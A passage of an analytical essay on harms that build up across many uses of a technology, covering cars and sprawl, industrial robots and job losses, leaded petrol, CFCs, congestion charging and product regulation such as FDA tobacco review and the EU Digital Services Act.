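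It is also a gross figure. Miner and colleagues say they do not weigh harms against benefits, and their total does not subtract the lives that ambulances have saved or the deaths that horses, carts and trains would have caused without motor vehicles. They focus on harms because they think decades of policy have paid them too little attention. That is a fair purpose for a review, but judging whether the car left the world worse off requires other evidence.

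For an argument about technologies that worked as designed, what the death toll includes matters more than its size. Nearly four-fifths of the annual deaths come from crashes, the harm that safety engineers have done most to reduce. Much of the remainder comes from exhaust pollution, which manufacturers can also reduce, as the histories of leaded petrol and the catalytic converter show. The toll barely reflects congestion, long commutes, lost bus routes and the isolation of people who can't drive. These are the aggregate harms in the strict sense, and nobody has a comparable worldwide estimate for them.

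According to the review, 43% of the people who died in crashes in 2019 were walking, cycling or using a wheelchair or similar aid. The world has only 16 cars for every 100 people, and many of the people harmed by cars have never owned one. Garfinkel's reassurance about technologies that mainly endanger their users does not apply to them.

### The case for sprawl

*Sprawl and Urban Growth* (2004), by Edward Glaeser and Matthew Kahn, is the best-known economic defence of sprawl. They argue that car-based living greatly improved the quality of life. Families got bigger homes and gardens, and commuting by car took Americans about half as long as commuting by public transport. Cleaner engines offset much of the environmental damage. In their view, the main social problem with sprawl is that some people cannot afford the cars it requires.

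The comparison of commuting times is weaker evidence than it seems. Public transport users are concentrated in the largest and most crowded cities, and the buses they ride are those still running after other riders left. A resident of the commuter town could also report that driving was faster than the bus. The evidence about homes is stronger. In many countries and over several generations, most people who could afford a suburban house bought one, and Baum-Snow found that homes near highways tended to be worth more than homes further away. Even Lewis Mumford, later a fierce critic of urban motorways, at first welcomed the car as an escape from the cramped industrial city.

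Mobility also makes people more productive. Duranton and Turner (2012) found that a 10% larger stock of interstates in 1983 led to about 1.5% more employment in a metropolitan area over the next 20 years, though some of those jobs may have come from other cities. Cars let workers choose among more employers and firms choose among more workers. Miner and colleagues acknowledge that cars also connect isolated towns and help some people with disabilities to travel. These benefits are as diffuse as the harms, so inspecting a single car would not reveal either.

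Defenders and critics also disagree about what caused the sprawl. Robert Margo (1992) attributed about 43% of American suburbanisation between 1950 and 1980 to rising incomes, since richer people buy more space. Leah Boustan (2010) estimated that each Black person who arrived in a northern or western city led 2.7 white residents to leave. Government subsidised the move with cheap mortgages, tax relief on mortgage interest and 90% of the cost of the interstates. Many suburbs also used zoning to require large plots and keep shops away from houses, even if residents might have liked shops within walking distance. These estimates can't simply be added to Baum-Snow's third, because they cover different periods and the causes affect each other. For example, higher incomes also helped people buy the cars that made suburban life possible.

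Race affected both who moved and who lost. Federal agencies and private lenders refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, and many suburbs kept Black buyers out. Weiwu (2024), in *Interstates and Inequality*, finds that these barriers, more than income differences, explain why interstates affected Black and white households so differently. When she removes the barriers in her model, so that Black families can live beyond the central neighbourhoods, the gap shrinks and all groups gain substantially from the highways.

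Glaeser and Kahn think sprawl follows almost inevitably once most people have cars, and they reject government policy and bad planning as explanations. They point out that sprawl has appeared nearly everywhere. Their defence of it gives the claim about precedents some unexpected support, because it makes the car the main cause and leaves only the size of the harm in dispute. Blaming zoning and racism instead makes the harm look worse, but it also weakens the case that the car is responsible.

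### The car and the choices made around it

Road deaths vary widely among rich countries, so the car alone does not determine them. In 2024 the United States had about 115 road deaths per million people and the European Union about 45. Europeans buy mechanically similar cars, although usually lighter ones, but they drive fewer miles, and their towns kept more of their trains and narrow streets. Even the Netherlands, which is famous for its bicycles, has far more cars per person than most of the world.

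American cities had choices too. In January 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors halted further freeway construction, which left the waterfront Embarcadero Freeway permanently unfinished, and protesters in other cities later stopped or altered many routes. Baum-Snow's estimate mostly measures the effect of such choices, because every city he studied had cars, and he compared places where government had built more highways with places where it had built fewer.

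Peter Norton's history *Fighting Traffic* (2008) starts earlier, around 1910, when most Americans thought of a city street as a place where people could walk, sell goods and let children play, and many saw the car as a dangerous intruder. As deaths rose, cities held parades in memory of children killed by drivers, and newspapers blamed the drivers. Car clubs, dealers and manufacturers feared that the public would restrict driving, so they promoted the word "jaywalker" ("jay" was slang for an ignorant country person). They also supported safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road, and gave newspapers accident reports that tended to blame pedestrians. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, other cities copied them, and by about 1930 streets were mainly for cars.

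In Norton's history, people objected to cars at the time, and organised interests defeated them. That is hard to reconcile with an account in which harmless-looking products spread and nobody foresaw the harm. His history applies more to road deaths than to sprawl, because the campaigners of the 1920s were worried about children being run over and had little to say about suburbs that did not yet exist.

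In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a law requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would stop it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. Local dealers and car clubs campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it by a large margin. Its supporters wanted to prevent deaths, but if such limits had spread and lasted, they would also have slowed the growth of the suburbs, because a commuter with half an hour to spare can reach only a quarter as much land at 25 miles an hour as at 50.

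## Industrial automation and the places that lost work

Factory robots are easier to make safe than cars because the public never goes near them. In January 1979 a robot arm at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. He was probably the first person killed by a robot. Engineers have since put much of what they know about preventing such deaths into ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), replaced one from 2011.

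Part 1 of the standard is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for companies that install them in a production line. The standard covers emergency stops, which a worker triggers by pressing a button, and protective stops, which a sensor can trigger, for example when somebody opens the gate in the safety fence. It also covers limits on how fast and how far the arm can move. A technician programming the robot from inside the fence holds a switch, and the arm stops if she lets go.

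Some robots work beside people without a fence. Under "speed and separation monitoring", the robot slows down or stops as someone approaches. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, she covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking before she is that close. Under "power and force limiting", the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure her. The 2025 edition adds a way to measure the maximum force of less powerful robots, as well as cybersecurity requirements.

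ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because people's safety beside a robot depends on the whole application. An arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife. This idea of safety is broader than the one behind a crash test, but ISO's standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. A trade union could use it to object to a gap in the robot's safety fence, but not to the purchase of the robot. The standard does not cover a welder who has lost his job to the robot, because he no longer works in the building.

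### When a machine adds work and when it removes it

Technology can raise productivity without raising the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain why in *Automation and New Tasks*. They divide production into tasks, which for a shirt include spinning, weaving, dyeing and selling. Automation lets a machine take over a task that people used to do, and the resulting fall in demand for labour is the displacement effect. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because cheaper production leads customers to buy more, and people are needed for the tasks that the machine can't do.

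The sum of all wages in an industry, which they call the wage bill, is

wage bill = value added × labour share,

where value added is what the industry earns after paying for materials, and the labour share is the part of it that goes to workers. Automation raises value added but always lowers the industry's labour share, so the wage bill can rise or fall.

Suppose a workshop makes 1,000 chairs a week. Each chair needs $20 of wood and four hours of work at $20 an hour, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost, which is $100. With a 40-hour week, the workshop employs 100 people. Sales are proportional to 1/p², where p is the price, so a 1% price cut raises them by about 2%. A machine then takes over one of the four hours of work on each chair.

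| | Price | Chairs a week | Hours of work per chair | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $100 | 1,000 | 4 | 100 |
| Machine that costs $19 a chair | $99 | 1,020 | 3 | 77 |
| Machine that costs $2 a chair | $82 | 1,487 | 3 | 112 |
| $19 machine, plus an hour of new work | $119 | 1,020 | 4 | 102 |

Both machines displace a quarter of the work on each chair. The $2 machine makes chairs so much cheaper that the workshop ends up hiring. The $19 machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, so customers save a dollar a chair and 23 people lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the $19 one "so-so technologies" and suggest automated customer service as an example. They consider such machines a greater threat to employment than brilliant ones.

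The result for the $2 machine depends on how customers respond to the lower price. If a 1% price cut raised sales by only about 1%, the workshop would sell 1,220 chairs and employ 91 people. Customers would then spend the same amount on chairs as before, so other industries would gain no sales to make up for the lost jobs.

In the last row, the workshop starts fitting each chair to its buyer, which takes an hour and is worth the extra $20 to customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect: new tasks give people work that machines can't yet do as well. They think it explains why two centuries of automation did not leave most people unemployed. When American farms mechanised between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, production shifted towards industry, where labour's share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

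They also estimate that displacement in the United States has been stronger since 1987 than in the four decades before, and that new tasks have done less to offset it. This evidence is indirect because they infer automation when an industry's labour share falls by more than changes in wages and the cost of capital can explain, assuming competitive markets. A fall caused by more powerful employers or weaker unions could therefore be mistaken for automation.

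### Robots in American towns

The effect of robots on jobs is hard to measure, partly because nobody has counted the robots in each town. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated the number from the mix of industries in each of 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. For example, if 20% of a zone's workers are in an industry that adds 10 robots per thousand workers, and the rest are in industries that add none, the zone's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers.

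A simple comparison of zones could mislead, because American carmakers might buy robots in response to a problem that would have cost jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its industries in 1970 and from the robots that the same industries later installed in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. This removes causes peculiar to the United States, but not a shock that hit the same industries in both the United States and those European countries, unless the researchers measured and adjusted for it.

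From 1993 to 2007 the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that an increase of this size lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot. Many of these jobs were outside the factories, because people who lost wages spent less in shops and on building work.

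The national loss is smaller, since people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits. Comparing zones cannot measure these benefits, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated them with a model in which a robot cuts costs by about 30%. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total. They advise more caution about these national estimates than about the local ones.

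Measured the same way, rising Chinese imports reduced local employment about 2.5 times as much as robots did. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, so robots can explain only a small part of the decline. This study does not support blaming robots for most factory closures.

The local estimates hold up to several checks. Zones that later had high exposure followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990, and leaving out Detroit does not change the result much. Investment in computers and other equipment had no similar effect, as the task framework would predict. The main weakness is that the data cover only 19 industries, and car factories had 38% of the robots, so the result depends heavily on a few industries. When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the loss of employment was about 40% smaller and the loss of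 wages about 40% larger, possibly because some people found work again at lower pay.

### Milder results abroad and inside firms

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. Total employment did not fall significantly, though the share of low-skilled workers did, as *You have been terminated* also notes. An average over 17 countries can hide large losses in some places, and a comparison of industries misses job losses at shops near a closed factory. But the study is good evidence against the idea that robots reduce employment wherever they are used.

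Germany has more robots per worker than the United States. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots there reduced manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Manufacturers tended to keep their existing staff and move them to new tasks, so most of the adjustment came from young people who started their careers outside manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the two countries differ partly because Germany has a shortage of middle-aged production workers, so a robot there saves more money and raises productivity more. German works councils may also matter, because they give employees a say when a company reorganises.

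More recent evidence from China is closer to the American results. Companies there bought more than half of the roughly 540,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang (2025) followed Chinese households and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced employment by about 7.5% and hourly earnings by about 9%. Workers who kept their jobs worked longer hours, and affected families borrowed more to keep up their spending.

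Studies of individual firms often make robots appear to increase employment. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters hired more people, but their competitors lost business to them and cut jobs, and total employment in the industry fell. Michael Koch and colleagues (2021) likewise found that Spanish firms grew after they adopted robots, while firms without robots lost jobs.

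Robots can create jobs at the company that buys them while reducing employment across the industry. If a company that adopts robots hires 10 people and its rivals lay off 15, an economist who compares adopters with their rivals will see the gain of 10 but may miss the net loss of 5. Firms that are already growing are also more likely to buy robots, which makes adopters look even better.

Research on individual workers helps reconcile these findings. Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen (2023) found that after Dutch firms adopted robots, people in routine manual jobs that robots could do had lower earnings and employment, while other workers gained. An average of the two groups could be close to zero even though the effect on each was substantial.

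Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic (2025) pooled 33 studies of robots and employment. They found that researchers were more likely to publish results showing job losses, and that the average effect was negligible after correcting for this. The finding makes a large worldwide loss of jobs unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about any one town, because the average combines places where other jobs replaced the lost ones, such as Germany, with places where they did not.

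### Injuries in the plant and deaths in the town

If robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks, factory work should become safer. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues tested this using injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. They measured exposure to robots much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had. An increase of 1.34 robots per thousand workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers, from an average of 7.1, and by 1.75 in manufacturing.

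These are rates per worker, so they don't fall just because a plant employs fewer people. Places that installed more robots after 2005 had not been following a different trend in the late 1990s. As robots spread, fewer of their residents worked in physically demanding jobs. The robots did not significantly reduce injuries that kept people away from work, the most serious category.

The same increase in robots had worse effects on the surrounding population. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5%, and people reported 14.9% more days of poor mental health. Suicides did not change significantly. A safety inspector at the factories would have found a real improvement, but his injury records would not have included the deaths in the town.

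| Outcome of 1.34 more robots per thousand workers | Change |
|---|---|
| Workplace injuries per 100 full-time workers | −1.2 |
| Injuries that kept people away from work | No significant change |
| Deaths from drugs and alcohol | +10.5% |
| Days of poor mental health | +14.9% |
| Suicides | No significant change |

The United States added only 0.37 robots per thousand workers between 2005 and 2011, much less than an increase of 1.34. By these estimates, that means about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers and about 3% more deaths from drugs and alcohol. The period includes the recession of 2007–2009, which hit carmaking areas hard. Recessions tend to reduce injury rates and worsen mental health, so some of the effects attributed to robots may have come from the recession.

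Gihleb and colleagues also followed individual workers in Germany, where the same kind of increase in robot exposure reduced reported disability by about 5% and had no significant effect on mental health. This fits the evidence that Germany avoided disruptive job losses, and suggests that the American harm came from losing work or fearing its loss, rather than from working near robots. However, an earlier study of similar German data found a decline in mental health.

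*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) examined American deaths from 1993 to 2007. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the study found that automation increased deaths from all causes among men and women aged 45 to 54. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed. According to Yale University's announcement of the study, one more robot per thousand workers led to about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men of that age, and nearly four per 100,000 women. The increase for men was about 1.5% of their death rate at the time.

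The two studies agree on drug deaths but not on suicide. They share a method and much of their data, so any mistake in how they measure exposure would affect both. Their agreement on drug deaths is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

Opioids are the main rival explanation. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (2026) lists automation and lost manufacturing jobs among the possible causes of America's high death rate, along with the overprescription of opioids from the late 1990s and the spread of fentanyl since 2013. If doctors prescribed more opioids in old industrial areas for reasons unrelated to automation, the robot studies may overstate the harm from automation. The causes could also have worked together, since people who lose their jobs may be more likely to become addicted when pills are easy to get.

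Evidence about individuals makes the link between lost work and early death more believable. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania through the mass layoffs of the 1980s. In the year after the men lost their jobs, their death rate was 50–100% higher than expected, and it was still 10–15% higher twenty years later. The study supports the claim that losing a good job can shorten a life, but most of these men did not lose their jobs to robots, and the study cannot show how many such job losses robots caused. I think the local loss of jobs is fairly well established for the United States, the fall in injuries is plausible, and the size of the effect on deaths is quite uncertain.

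### The handloom weavers

Britain's handloom weavers are the best-known example of workers ruined by a machine. Mechanised spinning helped them at first, because it made yarn cheap while people still wove it by hand, and the demand for weavers drew many newcomers into the trade. The historian Eric Hobsbawm reported that a weaver in Bolton earned about 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and less than 6 shillings in the early 1830s. Britain had around 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 by 1850.

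The power loom explains only part of this. Weavers' pay had already fallen a long way by 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with about 100,000 in 1833. The newcomers had pushed down wages, and war with France had disrupted trade. As with robots and Chinese imports, the machine arrived in an industry that already had other troubles. But it removed any chance of a recovery. Older weavers often stayed in the trade on very low pay while their children found work in the factories.

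Other workers also waited a long time for higher pay. Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He called the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen argued that the new machines made capital scarce and profits high, and that owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise the productivity and pay of most workers.

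Over both periods, output per worker grew about 2.8 times and real wages about 2.5 times, so workers eventually shared in most of the gains. Someone who began work in 1790 would have seen little of this before he died. Economic historians disagree about how long the pause in wage growth lasted, because the answer depends on how they measure wages and prices. Gregory Clark's figures, for example, show real wages rising much earlier in the nineteenth century. Wars and a fast-growing population also held wages down, so machines were not the only cause of the delay.

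### Is this the same kind of harm as a traffic jam?

Robots cause a distributional harm, a loss to some people from a change that benefits others. Welders lose, while car buyers, shareholders and the technicians who program the robots gain, so a vote on robots would divide people. The residents of the commuter town suffer a collective loss, in which nearly everyone is worse off. If they had known how much longer their journeys would become, they would all have voted to keep cars out.

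Economists often ask whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners from robots could, although help for displaced workers has usually covered only part of their losses. A person can therefore accept every estimate of the harm to industrial towns and still think robots were worth it. Nobody could defend the commuters' loss that way, because nobody in the commuter town gained.

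However, the gains from robots may not be much larger than the losses. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of the whole country, one more robot per thousand workers raises income from capital by 1.87%. Wages fall by 0.42% and the number of jobs by about 0.5%, so workers lose roughly 0.9% of their income. Since workers receive about two-thirds of all income in the model, their loss is about as large as the owners' gain. This rough calculation rests on many assumptions, but it suggests that early robots moved more income from workers to owners than they added to the total.

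A so-so technology can even make a society poorer if the people it displaces stay out of work. With the $19 machine, the 23 former chair workers lose about $18,800 a week in wages, and customers save about $1,000. If the workers soon find equally good jobs, society gains from the small saving, but otherwise the workshop is spending about $19,400 a week on machines to do work that idle people could have done. The usual argument that robots benefit society overall depends on displaced workers finding other productive work, and many in the hardest-hit towns did not.

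The answer also depends on whom one counts. A factory's closure can hurt nearly everyone in a small town, including the barber and people whose houses lose value, even though the country as a whole gains. To residents this looks like a collective loss, but the town couldn't have prevented it by keeping robots out of factories that had to compete with others. Similarly, a commuter couldn't bring back the old bus service by refusing to drive.

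## When changing the product removed the harm, and when it did not

No redesign of the welding robot would have kept the barber's customers in work. But engineers did reduce other harms that built up over millions of uses by changing the product. Such changes mainly reduce the harm per use, so growth in use can cancel much of the gain, as it did with American road deaths. The extra driving would hardly have mattered if deaths per mile had fallen almost to zero. The harm per mile from exhaust fumes came much closer to zero.

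### Lead and smog

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Knock occurs when some of the fuel in a cylinder ignites before the flame reaches it, and it limits the power of an engine of a given size. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust. Even small amounts can harm a child's developing brain.

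After lead poisoning killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to study leaded petrol. The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that the danger might be greater if the fuel became widely used, and it recommended more research. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the lead industry did most of that research.

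Lead began to disappear from American petrol largely because it ruins catalytic converters. Regulators required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974, in time for the first cars with converters. They then limited lead to protect health as well. From January 1986, refiners could put only 0.1 grams in each gallon of leaded petrol, down from 1.1 grams a year earlier. Refiners that cut lead faster than required could sell credits to slower ones. Congress banned lead in fuel for road vehicles from 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

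Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983) found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. James Pirkle and colleagues (1994) reported a fall of 78% between the late 1970s and 1988–1991, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder during those years, so the reduction of lead in petrol doesn't account for the whole decline.

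The catalytic converter was developed to reduce smog. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides into ozone, the main irritant in the air of Los Angeles. An inspector could have measured these ingredients at a car's exhaust pipe, but not the smog, which formed later in the air over the city.

A catalytic converter is a honeycomb in the exhaust system, coated with metals such as platinum. On the hot metal, unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Converters made since about 1980 also turn nitrogen oxides into harmless nitrogen. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by 90% within about five years. The companies said they couldn't meet the deadline, and regulators extended it, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had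 converters.

Carsten Warneke and colleagues (2012) estimated that levels of hydrocarbons and similar vapours in Los Angeles air fell about fifty-fold between 1960 and 2010, even though fuel use there nearly tripled. If vehicles had emitted all of these vapours, their emissions per gallon would have fallen about 150-fold. Ozone has declined much less because its chemistry is more complicated, and the region still exceeds the federal ozone limit.

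Catalytic converters let engineers remove carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, which result from imperfect combustion, without taking anything from the driver, but they could not remove carbon dioxide. Even perfect combustion produces carbon dioxide, and a converter slightly increases it. Reducing it required a more efficient engine, less driving or a different source of power. Electric motors have since made it possible to drive without exhaust, so invention can let engineers remove a harm that once seemed inseparable from a product.

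Makers can also design cars to pass emissions tests rather than to pollute less. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software to cheat on these tests. The software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on. It turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust while the cars were driven on the road.

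### The gas that was safe in the kitchen

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a clear example of a product that was safe for each user but dangerous when used at scale. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as sulphur dioxide, ammonia and methyl chloride, which could poison a family if they leaked. General Motors, which owned Frigidaire, set Midgley to work on a replacement in 1928. He and his colleagues chose a CFC because it was neither toxic nor flammable. To demonstrate both properties at a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it.

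CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they last in the air for decades and have time to drift up to the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 what happens there. Strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule, and the atom attacks ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone at that height blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Even careful testing of a refrigerator would not have revealed these effects.

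In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to phase out nearly all use by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund that covered much of their cost. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined.

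According to a January 2023 scientific assessment by the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, countries had phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. The assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Most manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in stages with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too. The switch to unleaded petrol caused a similar but smaller problem when some refiners replaced lead with MTBE, an additive that leaked from storage tanks and contaminated drinking water in Santa Monica, California.

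### Conditions for success

In all of these cases, the harm came from something users did not want for its own sake. Drivers wanted a smooth engine and refrigerator owners wanted cold milk, so engineers could remove the lead or replace the CFC with another gas without losing the benefit. The most important condition for such a fix is that the product can keep its benefit without the harmful part. Designers can often judge this in advance by asking what customers would miss.

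A rule also applied to every manufacturer. A Los Angeles driver who paid extra for a catalytic converter in 1970 would have cut the city's air pollution by a few millionths, and most of the benefit would have gone to other people. A carmaker that fitted converters voluntarily would have had to charge more than its rivals for a car that drove no better. Once all carmakers had to fit them, none lost customers to a competitor selling dirtier cars. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986, partly because it preferred a rule for everyone to an American rule that bound only its own plants.

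Substitutes also existed, although not always in a form anyone could buy. Chemists knew of the hydrofluorocarbon that later went into most car air conditioners, but nobody made it on a large scale until after the treaty. Refiners knew how to raise the quality of petrol without lead, at extra cost. Regulation gave companies a reason to bring the substitutes to market. This order of events complicates the claim that law succeeds only when engineers have already solved the problem.

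Finally, scientists could measure the overall result by tracking lead in blood samples and CFCs in the air, without inspecting every refiner or refrigerator. When Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected under the treaty, other researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

People who think product design can deal with aggregate harm may cite these cases, and so may people who think only law can. Engineers removed the harm by changing the product, but the makers had known about some of the damage for years and did not change the product until governments made them.

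### Harm that comes from the use itself

Congestion does not meet the most important of these conditions, because the space a car takes up is part of what makes it useful to the person inside. Making every car smaller would free road space at first, but induced demand would fill much of it. Cities that have reduced congestion have mostly done so by reducing how many people drive at busy times.

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most car drivers $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects the money, counted about 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge, a reduction of 11%. The charge raised roughly $550 million for public transport. Cody Cook, Shoshana Vasserman, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) compared New York with other American cities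 and found that traffic in the zone soon moved more than 10% faster. Speeds also rose on roads leading to the zone, although the cars themselves had not changed.

The evidence from Stockholm is even clearer because the city introduced its congestion charge, removed it and then brought it back. Traffic across the charging boundary fell by about a fifth during a trial in the first half of 2006, largely returned when the trial ended, and fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. London's charge, which began in 2003, kept many cars out of the centre, but within about five years delays were as bad as before. The city's transport authority blamed roadworks and its own decision to give more street space to buses and pedestrians.

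Job loss is even harder for engineers to remove, because saving labour is often the reason a manufacturer buys a robot. Governments have mostly tried to help workers after they lose their jobs. The main American programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, dates from 1962 and offers retraining, extended income support and help with moving to people who lose their jobs because of imports or because their employer moves production abroad. A welder replaced by a robot doesn't qualify unless trade also played a part.

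The evidence on the programme is mixed even for the workers it covers. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) found that four years after losing their jobs, participants still earned less than similar workers who had also lost their jobs but did not take part. But people who enter a long retraining course may have had worse prospects from the start, in ways that surveys don't measure.

Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided this problem by using differences between the government investigators assigned to applications, some of whom approve more than others. Workers whose cases happened to go to a generous investigator were much like those whose cases went to a strict one. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total. Most of the annual advantage had faded by the end of that period.

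Hyman's result suggests that retraining helps those who get it, but few people do. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) found that in the areas Chinese imports hit hardest, disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments under the programme. The programme's authorisation lapsed in July 2022, and the government has been unable to certify new groups of workers since then.

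The program's wage insurance deserves more attention than it gets. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to a cap, for two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those eligible for the insurance returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. Nothing in its design depends on trade, so a government could offer it as easily to people displaced by machines as to those displaced by imports.

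### A product test that counts non-users

Product regulators usually ask whether a product endangers its user, but American tobacco law also requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider people who don't use tobacco. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must normally satisfy the FDA that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must weigh the risks and benefits to the population as a whole, including whether the product makes existing users more or less likely to quit and non-users more or less likely to start.

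Whether a less harmful product reduces total harm can depend on who uses it and what they use next, which chemical tests of the product cannot show. Suppose a vape does a tenth as much harm as smoking, which does 1 unit of harm per person. If 10,000 smokers switch to it completely, they avoid 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 units of harm. If 50,000 people who would never have used nicotine also take up the vape, they suffer 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000 units, and the population is still 4,000 units better off. But if a tenth of these newcomers go on to smoke instead, their total harm rises to 5,000 × 1 + 45,000 × 0.1 = 9,500 units, and the population is 500 units worse off.

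The FDA has used this reasoning to authorise some nicotine products and reject others. In January 2025 it authorised 20 versions of Zyn, a nicotine pouch, after finding that many adult smokers and users of other tobacco switched to it and that few teenagers used it. It rejected many sweet-flavoured vape liquids because their makers had not shown that the benefits to adult smokers outweighed the appeal to young people. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach to these liquids in April 2025.

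But the law has large gaps. Cigarettes already on the American market in February 2007 did not have to pass the test, so the deadliest products were largely exempt. Many shops also sell vapes that the FDA never authorised. The agency has to predict who will take up a product before most of them have had the chance, and it can be wrong. Still, the law shows that a regulator who examines one product at a time can consider more than the person using it.

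### Europe's demands on the feed

It is not yet clear how far redesign can reduce the harm from feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" from their design and use, such as risks to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing how they rank posts. Unlike an American tobacco company, which needs approval before it sells a new product, a platform can launch first, and the European Commission has to find any violation afterwards.

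In 2026, the Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings on the design of feeds. These findings are accusations that the companies can answer, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Date | Platform | Main complaint | Redesign the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
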